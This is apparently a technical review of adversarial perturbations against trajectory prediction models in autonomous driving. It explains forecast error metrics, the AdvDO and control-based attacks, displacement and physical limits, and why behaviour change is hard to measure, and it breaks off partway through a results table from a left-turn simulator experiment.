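# Measuring behaviour change in adversarial traffic scenarios

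## Adversarial trajectories and how they are made

Self-driving software first detects nearby vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians, then forecasts where each will go over the next few seconds, and finally plans a path for the car that fits the forecast. The forecasts come from a trajectory prediction model, usually a neural network trained on recorded traffic. An adversarial trajectory is a vehicle path that researchers alter to make this software err. Typically they take a human driver's recorded path (the original trajectory), change it slightly, feed the changed version to the software and see how badly it does. The difference between the two paths is the perturbation.

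Such a test is informative only if the altered vehicle still behaves as the recorded driver did. If the driver went straight but the altered car is clearly turning, software that forecasts a turn is correct. Researchers have no accepted measure of whether an alteration preserves the behaviour, only proxies of varying quality.

### Forecasts and their errors

Much of this research uses nuScenes, a public collection of 1,000 driving scenes from Boston and Singapore. Its frames are annotated at 2 Hz (*nuScenes*, 2019), so a vehicle's path is a list of positions half a second apart. The standard set-up is still to give a model four past positions (two seconds) and have it forecast the next twelve (six seconds). Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026) follow it in *SIPTraj*. Small changes to the past positions can matter partly because there are only four of them.

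Two numbers summarise how wrong a forecast is. Average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance between the predicted and the true position over all future steps, and final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at the last step. With $\hat{y}(t)$ for the predicted position, $y(t)$ for the true one and $T$ future steps,

$$\text{ADE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat{y}(t)-y(t)\rVert, \qquad \text{FDE} = \lVert \hat{y}(T)-y(T)\rVert .$$

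Suppose a car drives straight while the forecast drifts another 30 cm to the left at each step. After twelve steps, the final displacement error (FDE) is 3.6 m, about the width of a lane, and the average displacement error (ADE) over all twelve steps is 1.95 m.

Most models predict several possible trajectories, and papers differ in which ones they score. Benchmark tables usually report the error of only the prediction closest to the true trajectory (minADE), while some attack studies use the most probable prediction or average over all of them. Comparing ADEs across papers therefore requires checking which predictions each paper scored.

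Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, give a lane-change example. A car drives straight ahead in the lane next to a self-driving car, with small, calculated deviations in its path. The prediction model wrongly forecasts that the car is about to change lane, so the self-driving car brakes to let it in. On a motorway, this needless braking could cause a rear-end collision. Zhang and colleagues regard an average forecast deviation of half a lane width, about 1.85 m, as the point where the error is likely to change the self-driving car's behaviour. In their experiments, 62.2% of attacks exceeded this threshold.

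The deviations can be small. *DTP-Attack* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) made models predict the wrong manoeuvre, such as a turn instead of a straight drive, in 41% to 81% of attempts with perturbations below 0.45 m. For each path it tries, the method needs only a yes-or-no answer on whether the forecast went wrong in the intended way. It starts from a path that already causes the intended error and moves it back towards the original for as long as the error persists.

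### Two kinds of adversarial scenario

In this literature, "adversarial" describes two different methods. In the first, which includes the lane-change example, researchers make small changes to a recorded path to fool a prediction model, and measure the effect as forecast error. In the second, they generate a whole manoeuvre that drives a vehicle into conflict with the tested car, and measure the effect by collisions or near misses.

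*SaFeR* (2026) gives clear examples of generated manoeuvres. In one, a vehicle travelling alongside the tested car cuts in sharply and forces it to slow down. In another, a parked vehicle pulls out just as the tested car arrives. It makes little sense to ask whether the parked vehicle still behaves like the original, which was standing still, because the test is meant to change its behaviour.

Sometimes an adversarial trajectory has no original because the vehicle was added to the scene. *Collision Snapshot Guided Time-Reversed Safety-Critical Scenario Generation* (2026) inserts extra vehicles into scenes from Waymo's motion dataset and reports, among other things, how often they hit the tested car and how often they leave the road. One reason to add vehicles is that some recordings have no nearby road user to turn into an adversary. According to *Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial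 Scenes* (2026), 30.39% of the driving logs in that dataset have no other road user within 10 m of the recording car.

A generated manoeuvre is realistic if some driver might plausibly make it in that place. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), a survey of traffic simulation, calls this requirement validity, meaning that the scenario must be physically plausible and represent something that could happen. The natural comparison is with how drivers in general behave.

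A small perturbation has to meet a narrower requirement because the comparison is with one particular driver. ADE compares the forecast with a true future, usually the one recorded for that driver. This makes sense only if the altered past could still lead to that future. Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues (2025) give the example of a driver at an intersection who is about to turn left across the path of an oncoming self-driving car. The attacker alters the driver's approach so that the model forecasts no turn. If the altered approach makes the turn impossible, that forecast is correct. The attack still scores a large error because the recorded future contains a turn, but it has not exposed a fault in the model.

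The two exercises can overlap, because a tiny perturbation can produce a dangerous manoeuvre. Schumann and colleagues also built an attack that alters both the past and future path, so that the turning car collides with the oncoming one while the forecast shows a safe turn. When they made this attack by adjusting the car's controls, the maximum change to the observed past averaged less than 8 cm, and about 72% of the altered paths ended in a collision. Whether the driver's behaviour has changed therefore depends on whether one measures the past or the future path.

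### Moving positions or changing the controls

An attacker can usually compute which deviations will work instead of guessing. With access to the model's internals, a researcher can calculate how each small change to the input affects the forecast error, adjust the input in the direction that raises the error, bring the result back within any limits, and repeat. This is called projected gradient descent. Methods differ in what the attacker adjusts at each step, and that choice affects how realistic the trajectory is.

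The obvious choice is to adjust the recorded positions themselves, as Zhang and colleagues do, scaling the perturbation down whenever it breaks a limit on distance, speed or acceleration. But each point can move independently of its neighbours. If positions are a tenth of a second apart and a single point moves forward 20 cm, the car has to travel 2 m/s faster than recorded over one interval and 2 m/s slower over the next. The implied acceleration changes by 20, −40 and then 20 m/s², which no road car can achieve. At the half-second spacing of nuScenes, the same 20 cm changes it by only 0.8, −1.6 and 0.8 m/s², which looks harmless, so coarse sampling can hide a violent motion.

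Schumann and colleagues measured the effect of moving positions in left turns recorded in a driving simulator and sampled ten times a second. The altered trajectories had average accelerations above 30 m/s², around three times gravity, for every attack goal they tried. The recorded drivers averaged 0.51 m/s².

The alternative is to alter what the driver does and let the positions follow. This requires a model of how a vehicle moves, and the common choice is the kinematic bicycle model. It is called a bicycle because it merges the two front wheels into one and the two rear wheels into one, and kinematic because it describes motion and ignores forces such as tyre grip. The version used here has two controls. One is acceleration $a$. The other is curvature $\kappa$, which stands in for steering and equals one divided by the radius of the turn. From the current speed $v$, heading $\theta$ and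 position $(x, y)$, Schumann and colleagues compute the state one time step $\Delta t$ later. With a prime for each new value, the update is

$$\begin{aligned}
v' &= v + a\,\Delta t\\
\theta' &= \theta + \kappa v\,\Delta t\\
x' &= x + v'\,\Delta t\,\cos\theta'\\
y' &= y + v'\,\Delta t\,\sin\theta' .
\end{aligned}$$

The equations also run backwards. Given a recorded path, the attacker first works out speeds and headings from successive positions, and then recovers the controls that must have produced them:

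$$a = \frac{v'-v}{\Delta t}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{\theta'-\theta}{v\,\Delta t}.$$

The procedure is to extract the controls from the recording, change them slightly, run the model forwards to get a new path, check the forecast, and repeat.

For example, a car starts one step at (0, 0) and drives along the x-axis at 10 m/s, and the recorded driver neither accelerates nor steers. With $\Delta t$ = 0.1 s, the next recorded position is (1.00, 0). The attacker sets the acceleration to 1 m/s² and the curvature to 0.02 per metre, a gentle bend with a radius of 50 m. Speed becomes 10.1 m/s and heading becomes 10 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.02 radians, a little over one degree. The new position is about (1.01, 0.02), so the perturbation moves the car about one centimetre forwards and two to the left.

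Holding those same controls for a full second, though, puts the car about 1.2 m to the left, pointing 12 degrees away from its lane. A car of ordinary width that started in the middle of the lane is then over the line. Both control changes are well within the limits Schumann and colleagues set (2 m/s² and 0.05 per metre), and any car could drive the resulting path, but anyone watching would see a car leaving its lane. Changing the path through the controls keeps it physically possible but doesn't constrain the behaviour, so Schumann and colleagues add a separate penalty to keep the path near the original.

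Keeping trajectories physically possible weakens the attack. In the same left-turn experiment, the model's ADE was 0.115 m on unaltered paths. Attacking positions raised it to 4.045 m, while attacking controls, under the same kind of position limit, raised it to 1.030 m. Much of the position attack's apparent strength came from motions that no vehicle can make.

### AdvDO and the two parts of attack fidelity

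Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2022) introduced the approach of altering the controls to this field in *AdvDO*, short for "adversarial dynamic optimization". They wanted to attack prediction models in a way that a real car could carry out on a real road. Positions half a second apart are too sparse to yield reliable accelerations, so the first stage of their method reconstructs a dense path. It interpolates between the recorded points, recovers the controls, and adjusts them until the path passes through the recorded points and stays within plausible limits. The second stage changes those controls to raise the forecast error, with penalties for coming close to other vehicles, exceeding physical limits and straying from the original path. Their bicycle model is nearly the same as the one above, but it updates position using the old speed and heading, so a change in the controls affects position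 one step later.

They ran two variants of the attack on the 150 validation scenes of nuScenes. Opt-init fixes the car's state at the start of the observed history, and Opt-end fixes it at the moment of the forecast. They compared both with Zhang and colleagues' position-moving attack, labelled "search". They attacked two prediction models, AgentFormer and Trajectron++, and the figures here are for the versions that also receive a map.

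| Attack | ADE, AgentFormer (m) | ADE, Trajectron++ (m) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.83 | 1.88 |
| search | 2.34 | 2.53 |
| Opt-end | 2.23 | 2.48 |
| Opt-init | 3.39 | 3.20 |

Both models are now outdated. *SAIL* (2026) reports errors on nuScenes (minADE, best of five guesses) of 1.88 m for Trajectron++ and 1.97 m for AgentFormer, against 1.18 m for its own model. Liu and colleagues compare scores with newer predictors such as MTR, Wayformer and DeMo, and AgentFormer appears only in an illustration. Attack research has been slow to adopt newer models. Li and colleagues still test Trajectron++, as do Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) in *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*. Bad input can affect newer models too. *Mind the Noise* (2026) found that DeMo++ loses accuracy steadily as random error in the reported positions grows,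 although random error is different from an attack. Still, an adversarial trajectory is tailored to the model it is meant to fool, so the AdvDO figures, including those on realism, describe trajectories built against outdated predictors.

AdvDO's definition of a realistic attack has held up better than the rest of the paper. Cao and colleagues require an adversarial trajectory to be dynamically feasible, so that a real vehicle could drive it, and to show behaviour similar to the original history. Together, these requirements make up attack fidelity. The behaviour must be similar because, they argue, a large alteration makes it hard to tell whether a changed forecast reflects a fragile model or a history that now means something else.

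They checked feasibility directly, by measuring the share of trajectories that break a limit on curvature, but they had no direct check for behaviour. Their appendix calls measuring behaviour change quantitatively "a common challenge" and offers an approximation based on how strongly the altered vehicle affects the plans of the road users around it.

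## Why behaviour change has no direct measure

Behaviour change is hard to measure directly because an attacker usually has only a list of positions, and researchers disagree about how to turn positions into manoeuvres. If every path were labelled with the driver's manoeuvre, one could compare the labels before and after the alteration.

### From coordinates to manoeuvres

Some datasets do label manoeuvres. *EMT* (Abdel Madjid, Mebrahtu and colleagues, 2025) describes dashcam recordings from the United Arab Emirates in which human annotators labelled vehicles frame by frame as keeping their lane, merging, turning, braking, stopped or reversing. *LOKI* (2021) also has frame-by-frame labels for vehicles and pedestrians. Such datasets are scarce because annotation is slow. Each EMT video lasts about three minutes and took around 70 hours to annotate, including drawing boxes around every road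 user. *IMPACT* (2025) generates manoeuvre labels automatically for the large Waymo and Argoverse collections.

Automatic labels come from geometric rules. *CARE* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses one designed mainly for pedestrians and cyclists. It labels road users as stopped if they have barely moved over the last few time steps. For everyone else, it compares the direction of movement in the last observed time step with the direction from the last observed position to a later one. A difference of more than 12.5 degrees to the left or right counts as a turn in that direction, and anything else counts as going straight. Gao and colleagues call the results proxy labels.

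The same rule would give wrong results for cars. A car that moves over by one lane (3.7 m) in the course of 60 m changes direction by only about 3.5 degrees, so it counts as going straight. A car that stays in its lane round a left-hand bend of 100 m radius counts as turning left, because its direction has changed by 14 degrees after 50 m. The EMT annotators can see the road, so they can label a car circulating in a roundabout as keeping its lane, although its heading changes all the way round.

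Even a manoeuvre as simple as a lane change has no agreed beginning. A lane change is easy to detect because the vehicle crosses a line, as *Prediction of Highway Lane Changes Based on Prototype Trajectories* (2019) points out, but its start and end are harder to define. That paper defines the start as the moment sideways speed passes 0.2 m/s. The threshold is 0.1 m/s in *Lane-Change Initiation and Planning Approach for Highly Automated Driving on Freeways* (2020), 0.15 m/s in *Why Studying Cut-ins?* (2024) and 0.34 m/s in *Driving Style Recognition Like an Expert Using Semantic Privileged Information* (2025). *Evolutionary Physics-Informed Temporal Fusion for Lane-Change Intention Prediction* (2025) uses position instead, requiring the car to be at least 0.2 m from the lane centre and to keep moving the same way for another half second. For a smooth lane change of 3.5 m in six seconds, these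 definitions put the start anywhere between 0.2 and 0.9 seconds after the car first moves sideways, which is a wide spread when the prediction model receives only two seconds of history.

Suppose an attack makes a car drift sideways at a steady 0.3 m/s, or 60 cm over those two seconds. If the car later crosses the line, the lane change starts inside the altered stretch under three of the four speed thresholds. If it never crosses, there was no lane change and so no start time to find. Applying these definitions requires knowing what the car did next, but an altered history never happened, so no real events followed it.

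Forecasts raise the same difficulty. Li and colleagues note that prediction models return coordinates without probabilities for named manoeuvres, which makes an attack's goal harder to define. When they try to make a model forecast a left turn, they measure how far left of the true path the forecast lies, on average, over the future steps. They count the attack as a success if this average passes a threshold, which a forecast lane change could do as well as a forecast turn.

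Labels also leave out the driver's purpose. EMT's annotators tag a car as "braking" whether it slows to let a pedestrian cross or for any other reason. If an attacker delays the braking until the car has passed the pedestrian, the tag stays the same even though the driver no longer yields.

### The same movement in different places

A car 1.7 m wide in the middle of a 3.7 m lane has a metre to spare on each side. Moving it half a metre to the left would not matter to other drivers. If the car were already 70 cm left of the middle, the same shift would put its wheels 20 cm into the next lane.

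*Modeling mandatory and discretionary lane changes using dynamic interaction networks* (2022) reports that drivers who had to leave their lane tended to stay very close to the marking for a long time before crossing it. An alteration that makes a car stay close to the marking can therefore make it look like it is waiting for a gap, in which case forecasting a lane change is reasonable. Human drivers also have clues that a list of coordinates leaves out, such as the turn signal, which Abdel Madjid and colleagues mention alongside sideways drift as a sign of a coming lane change.

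A predicted path can also be drivable but wrong for the road. *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes attacks in which the predicted paths often stayed smooth while leaving the lane or overshooting the exit of a turn. Detecting these errors requires knowing where the lanes are.

### A future that no longer fits

The recorded future followed from the original past, and the attacker has replaced that past.

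Schumann and colleagues use the example of a driver about to turn left in front of an oncoming self-driving car. If the recorded driver enters a curve of 10 m radius at 6 m/s, the sideways acceleration is the speed squared divided by the radius, or 3.6 m/s². The attacker then adds 1.3 m/s² of forward acceleration during the last 1.1 seconds of the approach. The car is now only 0.8 m ahead of its recorded position but 1.4 m/s faster, and taking the same curve at that speed requires a sideways acceleration of 5.5 m/s². Few drivers would attempt that, and a wet road might not allow it. The driver could brake first or swing wide, but either way the car would leave the recorded positions, which the forecast has to match.

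Schumann and colleagues conclude that the error is then not a meaningful measure of the model's robustness. In their later paper on randomized smoothing, they note that attack studies typically run this risk. Their remedy is to keep both the altered past and the altered future close to the recording. In the left-turn experiment, this reduced the ADE of the attack on controls from 1.03 m to 0.25 m, partly because the extra limit forces smaller perturbations.

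Showing that a future was reachable does not show that it would have happened. In the simulator recordings behind that experiment, drivers turned either in front of the oncoming car or behind it. A driver who waited might have gone first if they had arrived slightly faster, but each recording contains only one choice, and no one can return the same driver to the same junction and change the last second before the turn. Other road users might also have reacted differently, but when Cao and colleagues tested their attacks on a planner, the surrounding vehicles replayed their recorded paths.

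Even with an unaltered past, the same driver would not drive the same path twice. Those simulator recordings contain 1,024 left turns by 16 people, with an oncoming car that always went straight at constant speed, yet we would not expect any two of the paths to coincide. *Prediction of Highway Lane Changes Based on Prototype Trajectories* reports that the course of a lane change on a motorway varies greatly with the traffic and the driver's style. An altered path could therefore differ from the original as much as a second attempt would and still show the same behaviour. Distinguishing this ordinary variation from a change in behaviour requires many recordings of the same manoeuvre in the same place, but most driving datasets are designed for variety instead.

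It doesn't settle the matter that an altered path looks human, either. Someone turning right drives just as humanly as someone going straight on.

### When a changed forecast is right

Cao and colleagues worry about large alterations because these can change what a vehicle's history implies about its future motion. The forecast error cannot distinguish a model that overreacted to the alteration from one that correctly predicted different behaviour.

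A car that really begins to turn is a good test case. The recorded driver crosses a junction in a straight line at 6 m/s. The attacker bends the last second of the history into a left-hand curve of 20 m radius, so at the moment of the forecast the car points 17 degrees to the left and is 0.9 m from its recorded position. Given this history, an ideal model forecasts that the car will finish the turn and drive down the side road. Measured against the recorded future, its forecast has an ADE of about 17 m and a final error of about 38 m. By comparison, AdvDO's stronger attack raised AgentFormer's ADE to only 3.39 m. A model that forecast the recorded path despite the turn would have zero error.

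AdvDO penalises a path only if it strays more than 1 m from the original, and the turning car stays within that limit. Staying close to the original path makes a change of meaning less likely but doesn't rule it out.

Many altered histories will fall in between. Suppose a car drifts 40 cm towards a motorway exit, and this raises the real chance that it will leave from one in twenty to one in four. A model is right to shift its forecast by that much, but it has overreacted if it switches entirely to the exit. Telling the two apart requires data on how often drivers who drift like this leave, which an attack study doesn't normally collect.

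The argument weakens as the alterations get smaller. If a path moves by less than the error of the sensors that tracked it, it is hard to argue that the driver's behaviour has changed, and a large change in the forecast then looks like a fault in the model.

### What plays the part of the label

Attacks on prediction models developed from attacks on image classifiers, in which the attacker slightly changes a picture's pixels until the classifier mislabels it. The attacker keeps the change small so that a person would still give the picture its original label, which makes it clear that the classifier is wrong.

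A small change to an image can make its original label wrong. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, looked for small changes that alter what people see. Changing 20 pixels, for example, turned a handwritten 3 into a 5. They altered 100 digits and counted a success when at least 70% of the human labellers agreed on a new label. Under a commonly used limit (no pixel may change by more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1), an automated method succeeded on 37% of the digits, and changes made by hand succeeded on 88%. One classifier was mathematically proven to keep giving the original, correct label on 87% of test images under any change within that limit. On the images altered by hand, it agreed with people only 12% of the time. It was wrong because it kept the same label when the digit had changed, just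 as a prediction model would be wrong if it ignored a turning car.

Tramèr and colleagues also prove that building a distance aligned with human labels is as hard as building a perfect classifier. A distance is aligned if every input is nearer to all inputs with the same label than to any input with a different one. With such a distance, one labelled example of each class would be enough to classify every new input correctly, by giving it the label of the nearest example.

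Ordinary distance between paths is not aligned in this sense. In the junction example, a driver who goes straight across 8% faster than recorded ends a two-second history 0.96 m ahead of the original. The turning car ends only 0.9 m away, so it is nearer to the original than the faster car that still goes straight. A measure that always ranked such pairs correctly would be a perfect recogniser of driving behaviour. It would also need the road layout as an input, since the same path can be lane-keeping on one road and a turn on another. The result doesn't rule out a measure that is usually right, which may be enough in practice.

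Trajectory attacks usually treat the recorded future as the correct answer, as image attacks do with the human label. But the recorded future followed the unaltered history. If the alteration changes the driver's behaviour, using that future is like scoring a classifier against the label 3 after the picture has become a 5. Zhang and colleagues note that, unlike in image attacks, an altered path has to be natural, meaning that it obeys physical rules and could happen on a real road. A natural path can still show different behaviour, such as a left turn. To keep the behaviour the same, they rely on a limit of 1 m on how far any point may move, which they say works by "preserving the original driving behavior". They base this claim on lane and vehicle widths and don't test it on people.

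### Scoring an attack by its own limits

Because there is no label to check, researchers use proxies, often one that the attack itself has already kept small. Li and colleagues treat closeness to the original as what keeps a path realistic, and cite their small perturbations as a strength of the method. But the method searches for paths close to the original, so the figure of 0.45 m measures how well the search worked. It does not show whether the driver is still doing the same thing, because the search did not test for that.

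AdvDO has a milder form of the problem. The attack penalises distance from the original path, and Cao and colleagues then report that its paths resemble the originals more closely than those of Zhang and colleagues' attack on several curve-similarity measures. The measures use different formulas from the penalty, but their scores generally fall as two paths move closer together. Zhang and colleagues' attack only caps the distance, so nothing holds the path closer once it is within the cap. One would expect AdvDO to do better in this comparison even if neither attack, or both, changed the drivers' behaviour.

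A proxy that has served as a constraint is also less trustworthy because the attack searches the paths within its limit for the one with the largest forecast error. A genuine change of manoeuvre produces very large errors, as the turning car did, so the search will tend to find any such paths that the limit allows. Even if most paths within 0.9 m of a recording are harmless, the one that the attack selects may not be. When Schumann and colleagues constrained only the past in their attack on controls, the largest shift in each path averaged 0.84 m, close to the cap of 0.9 m.

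A number of this kind is still useful for checking that the constraint held and for comparing the strength of attacks that moved the car equally far. A quantity that the attack never optimised is better evidence about behaviour. Cao and colleagues' measure of influence on other road users is one example, since their attack did not use it.

### Tests for a good measure

A good measure would give low scores to differences that don't matter. The simulator turns can be used to check this. Two left turns by the same person, both made ahead of the oncoming car, should get a low score even though their paths differ. A good measure would also give a high score when the manoeuvre changes, however little the car has moved. The car that starts to turn at the junction should therefore score well above the one that crosses 8% faster, but distance ranks them the other way round.

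A separate test should check whether a measure of behaviour change accounts for context. The test scores the same pair of original and altered paths twice, first in the middle of a wide lane and then along the marking beside an exit. The two scores should differ. Any formula that takes only the two paths as input will fail this test because it has no information about the road.

The scores should also agree with people's judgements, which could be collected by adapting Tramèr and colleagues' procedure to driving. Researchers would show a panel of drivers the altered path on a map, ask what the car is doing, and count the behaviour as changed if at least 70% agree on an answer that doesn't fit the original. The measure should reproduce those verdicts on paths that its designers did not use to tune it. Drivers will sometimes disagree, for instance over whether a car drifting towards an exit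 is already leaving. The score in such cases should not be very high or very low, because that would imply more certainty than the panel had.

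## Distance from the original path and physical limits

Most attack studies try to preserve the driver's behaviour by limiting how far the altered car may move from its recorded position. This limit requires no map or manoeuvre labels, and the argument for it is that a car that stays in its lane is probably still doing what it was doing before.

### Caps from lane and car widths

Zhang and colleagues derive their limit from the free space beside the car. A car in the middle of its lane can move sideways by

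$$d_{\max} = \frac{w_{\text{lane}} - w_{\text{car}}}{2}$$

before it reaches the line, where $w_{\text{lane}}$ and $w_{\text{car}}$ are the two widths. Their datasets have urban lanes about 3.7 m wide and cars about 1.7 m wide, so the cap is (3.7 − 1.7)/2 = 1.0 m. Schumann and colleagues assume a 3.5 m lane and the same car, which gives (3.5 − 1.7)/2 = 0.9 m.

The calculation holds only for a car that starts in the centre of its lane, as Zhang and colleagues state. The car must also point along the lane. If a car 4.5 m long turns by five degrees, it takes up almost 40 cm more width, and the clearance on each side falls from 1 m to about 80 cm. A bus 2.5 m wide has only 60 cm on each side even when it is centred and straight.

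Both studies apply the cap in every direction, although lane width is only relevant to sideways movement. At 30 m/s, a car covers a metre in a thirtieth of a second, so a shift of that size forwards or backwards would go unnoticed. But if a car is waiting at a stop line, a metre forwards may mean that the driver has set off. Inside junctions, where drivers turn left, there are often no lane markings from which to derive a cap.

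### Hard caps and soft penalties

Studies differ in how firmly they enforce the limit. Zhang and colleagues multiply the whole perturbation by the largest factor between 0 and 1 that satisfies every limit, so no path can end up outside the limits. For example, if the limit is 1 m and one point has moved 2 m and the others 40 cm, they halve all the shifts, to 1 m and 20 cm.

AdvDO has a penalty instead. Cao, Xiao and colleagues, in the *Supplementary Material* to that paper, define it as

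$$\ell(d) = \frac{d}{\varepsilon} - \frac{1}{1+e^{-d/\varepsilon}} + \frac{1}{2},$$

where $d$ is the distance between the adversarial and the original path and $\varepsilon$ is a tolerance of 1 m. They call this half a lane width, but half of a 3.7 m lane is 1.85 m. One metre is the clearance beside a centred car.

The printed formula penalises even deviations smaller than 1 m and has no threshold at that distance. The main paper's description of the penalty as a soft clip with a range of 1 m suggests otherwise. If $d$ is treated as the displacement of a single point, the penalty is 0 for an unaltered path, 0.38 at half a metre, 0.77 at 1 m and 1.62 at 2 m. The attack multiplies this penalty by 0.1 and weighs it against the average forecast error in metres. Going from 1 m to 2 m adds 0.085 to the weighted penalty, so the attack benefits if the extra metre adds at least 9 cm to the forecast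 error. The car that begins to turn at a junction, 0.9 m from its recorded position, would incur a weighted penalty of about 0.07 in exchange for a forecast error of 17 m.

In *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models*, a master's thesis that led to the study by Schumann and colleagues, Hagenus (2024) also objects that the penalty sets no absolute limit, so some paths may deviate a long way. AdvDO has hard limits, but they apply to acceleration and curvature. The worked example of the bicycle model showed that modest controls held for a second are enough to take a car out of its lane.

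Schumann and colleagues also add a penalty, but theirs rises without limit as the path approaches the cap:

$$\ell(d) = -\ln(d_{\max} - d).$$

With $d_{\max}$ = 0.9 m, the barrier term is 0.1 for an unmoved point, 2.3 for a point moved 0.8 m and 4.6 for one moved 0.89 m. A large enough step could still jump over the barrier, so the method halves any step that would land outside the limit until it lands inside, which makes $d_{\max}$ a hard cap.

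### Which distance to measure

After the attack has finished, the usual summary is the largest or the average shift of the observed positions. Write $p(t)$ for the recorded position, $\tilde p(t)$ for the altered one and $H$ for the number of observed steps. Maximum and mean displacement are then

$$D_{\max} = \max_t \lVert \tilde p(t) - p(t)\rVert, \qquad D_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_t \lVert \tilde p(t) - p(t)\rVert .$$

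It helps to report both the maximum and the mean distance from the original path. If one of twelve positions is 84 cm out and the rest are untouched, the maximum is 84 cm and the mean is 7 cm, which looks like a measurement error. If the car drifts steadily until it is 84 cm out, the maximum is the same but the mean is 42 cm, which looks more like a driver intentionally changing course.

Both formulas compare positions at the same moment, which Schumann and colleagues call a time-specific distance. Their alternative, a trajectory-specific distance, compares each altered position with the nearest point on the recorded path, regardless of when the recorded car was there.

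The time-specific and trajectory-specific distances differ when a car brakes. In one example, a recorded car drives straight ahead at 10 m/s for two seconds. The altered car follows the same line but brakes at 3 m/s², so after two seconds it is 6 m behind and has slowed to 4 m/s. The time-specific distance is 6 m, far beyond any of the caps, but the trajectory-specific distance is zero because the altered car never leaves the recorded line. On a road with a pedestrian crossing ahead, zero is plainly wrong, because only one driver is stopping. If the altered car accelerates instead, the trajectory-specific distance begins to grow once the car passes the last recorded position, where the line ends.

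Schumann and colleagues recognise this risk. For the observed path, they test a combination that lets the car run early or late along its line but requires it to be near its recorded position at the moment of the forecast. They limit the future path by trajectory-specific distance alone because they consider a looser limit enough to preserve the manoeuvre. That is reasonable for a left turn, which remains a left turn if it happens half a second later, but less so for a decision to go first or wait, which is largely a matter of timing.

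### Limits on the motion itself

A path can stay within a metre of the recording and still be impossible to drive, so many studies also limit the motion. Zhang and colleagues base their limits on all the trajectories in the test dataset. They calculate the mean and standard deviation of speed, of acceleration along and across the direction of travel, and of the rate at which those accelerations change. An altered path must keep each of these quantities within three standard deviations of its mean. If the values were normally distributed, each range would include more than 99% of the values in the dataset.

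Errors in the recordings affect limits of this kind. Cao and colleagues point out that the largest acceleration in nuScenes is over 20 m/s², whereas a top sports car reaches about 10 m/s². This comparison slightly overstates the problem, because the limit is three standard deviations rather than the maximum, so one absurd value does not let every attack accelerate at 20 m/s². But such values still increase the standard deviation, which loosens the limit. Published vehicle limits would be better where they are available.

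They also argue that the attack should limit curvature, which corresponds directly to the angle of the steering wheel, instead of changes of heading. A limit on sideways acceleration also allows impossible turns at low speed. A car moving at 1 m/s round a circle of 2 m radius has a sideways acceleration of only 0.5 m/s², well within any realistic limit, but an ordinary car cannot turn that tightly.

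Cao and colleagues count the adversarial trajectories that exceed a realistic limit on curvature. In their main results, the violation rate is 9% to 14% for Zhang and colleagues' "search" attack, depending on the prediction model, and 0% for AdvDO. A second set of results, which weights errors by their effect on planning, gives 11% to 19% for the search attack on the same four models, and the paper does not explain the difference. The appendix also inverts the definition of the violation rate, dividing the total number of trajectories by the number of violations. AdvDO's rate would then require division by zero, so the published percentages evidently use the number of violations divided by the total.

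AdvDO's 0% follows from its design, because the attack never leaves the permitted range of controls. Cao and colleagues got a more informative result when they reran the search attack with realistic values for a vehicle and a limit on curvature. Violations fell to zero, and most of the increase in prediction error disappeared. Against AgentFormer with a map, the original attack had raised ADE from 1.83 m to 2.34 m, but the corrected version raised it only to 1.88 m. Against Trajectron++ with a map, the increase shrank from 0.65 m to 0.05 m.

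The correction removed roughly nine tenths of the attack's effect, but only about one trajectory in ten had broken the curvature limit, so impossible curves cannot account for the whole reduction. The new limits also cover speed and acceleration, which the violation rate does not count, so the share of undriveable paths was probably higher than reported. Some of the reduction may also come from how the attack enforces its limits. It shrinks the whole perturbation to fix the worst point, so a stricter limit can suppress harmless shifts.

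### How small shifts become large accelerations

Distance and acceleration come apart because acceleration depends on how quickly the shifts change. Take a car at constant speed $v$ and move its recorded positions alternately forwards and backwards by $e$ metres, so that at step $k$ it appears at

$$x_k = v k\,\Delta t + (-1)^k e .$$

Its apparent acceleration is the change in speed between two successive intervals, divided by the time step:

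$$a_k = \frac{x_{k+1} - 2x_k + x_{k-1}}{\Delta t^2}.$$

The steady motion cancels out. At an even step the two neighbours each contribute $-e$ and the middle position contributes $-2e$, for a total of $-4e$. At an odd step the signs reverse. The size of the acceleration is therefore always

$$|a| = \frac{4e}{\Delta t^2}.$$

The same 10 cm position errors produce accelerations of 40 m/s² when positions are 0.1 s apart and 1.6 m/s² when they are 0.5 s apart.

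The formula also gives the cap on displacement that would be needed to guarantee a driveable path by itself. If an ordinary car can accelerate at no more than 6 m/s², positions half a second apart may shift in alternating directions by up to 37.5 cm each. For positions a tenth of a second apart, the limit is 1.5 cm. The usual cap of 1 m would allow accelerations of 16 m/s² at half-second intervals and 400 m/s² at tenth-of-a-second intervals.

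The same arithmetic applies to errors in the original recordings. At ten samples a second, a jitter of 1 cm looks like an acceleration of 4 m/s². Schumann and colleagues smooth their recordings before using them. If the 20 m/s² in nuScenes was calculated from positions half a second apart, jitter could only produce it through alternating errors of 1.25 m, so gross mistakes in a few tracks are a more likely cause.

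### Left turns in a driving simulator

The fullest comparison of the two proxies is the left-turn experiment by Schumann and colleagues, which covers 1,024 simulator turns by 16 drivers. The prediction model, Trajectron++, receives twelve past positions of the turning car, a tenth of a second apart, and forecasts the next twelve. It makes each forecast when the oncoming car could only just stop before the junction, so a mistake may leave no time to correct it. The model makes 100 predictions per scene, and ADE is averaged over all of them.

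A model trained only on these recordings would have learned only to turn left and wait, and it might fail on an altered path because the path was unfamiliar. Schumann and colleagues therefore also trained their model on nuScenes. They attacked it by moving positions freely, by moving them within Zhang and colleagues' data-based limits, and by changing the controls. Each attack had four versions, which aimed to raise the average error, raise the final error, make the model predict a false collision, or hide a real one. The table gives the results for attacks on the average error with a time-specific cap of 0.9 m.

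| What the attack changes | ADE (m) | Maximum displacement (m) | Mean displacement (m) | Mean acceleration (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.115 | – | – | 0.51 |
| Positions | 4.045 | 0.770 | 0.195 | 53.4 |
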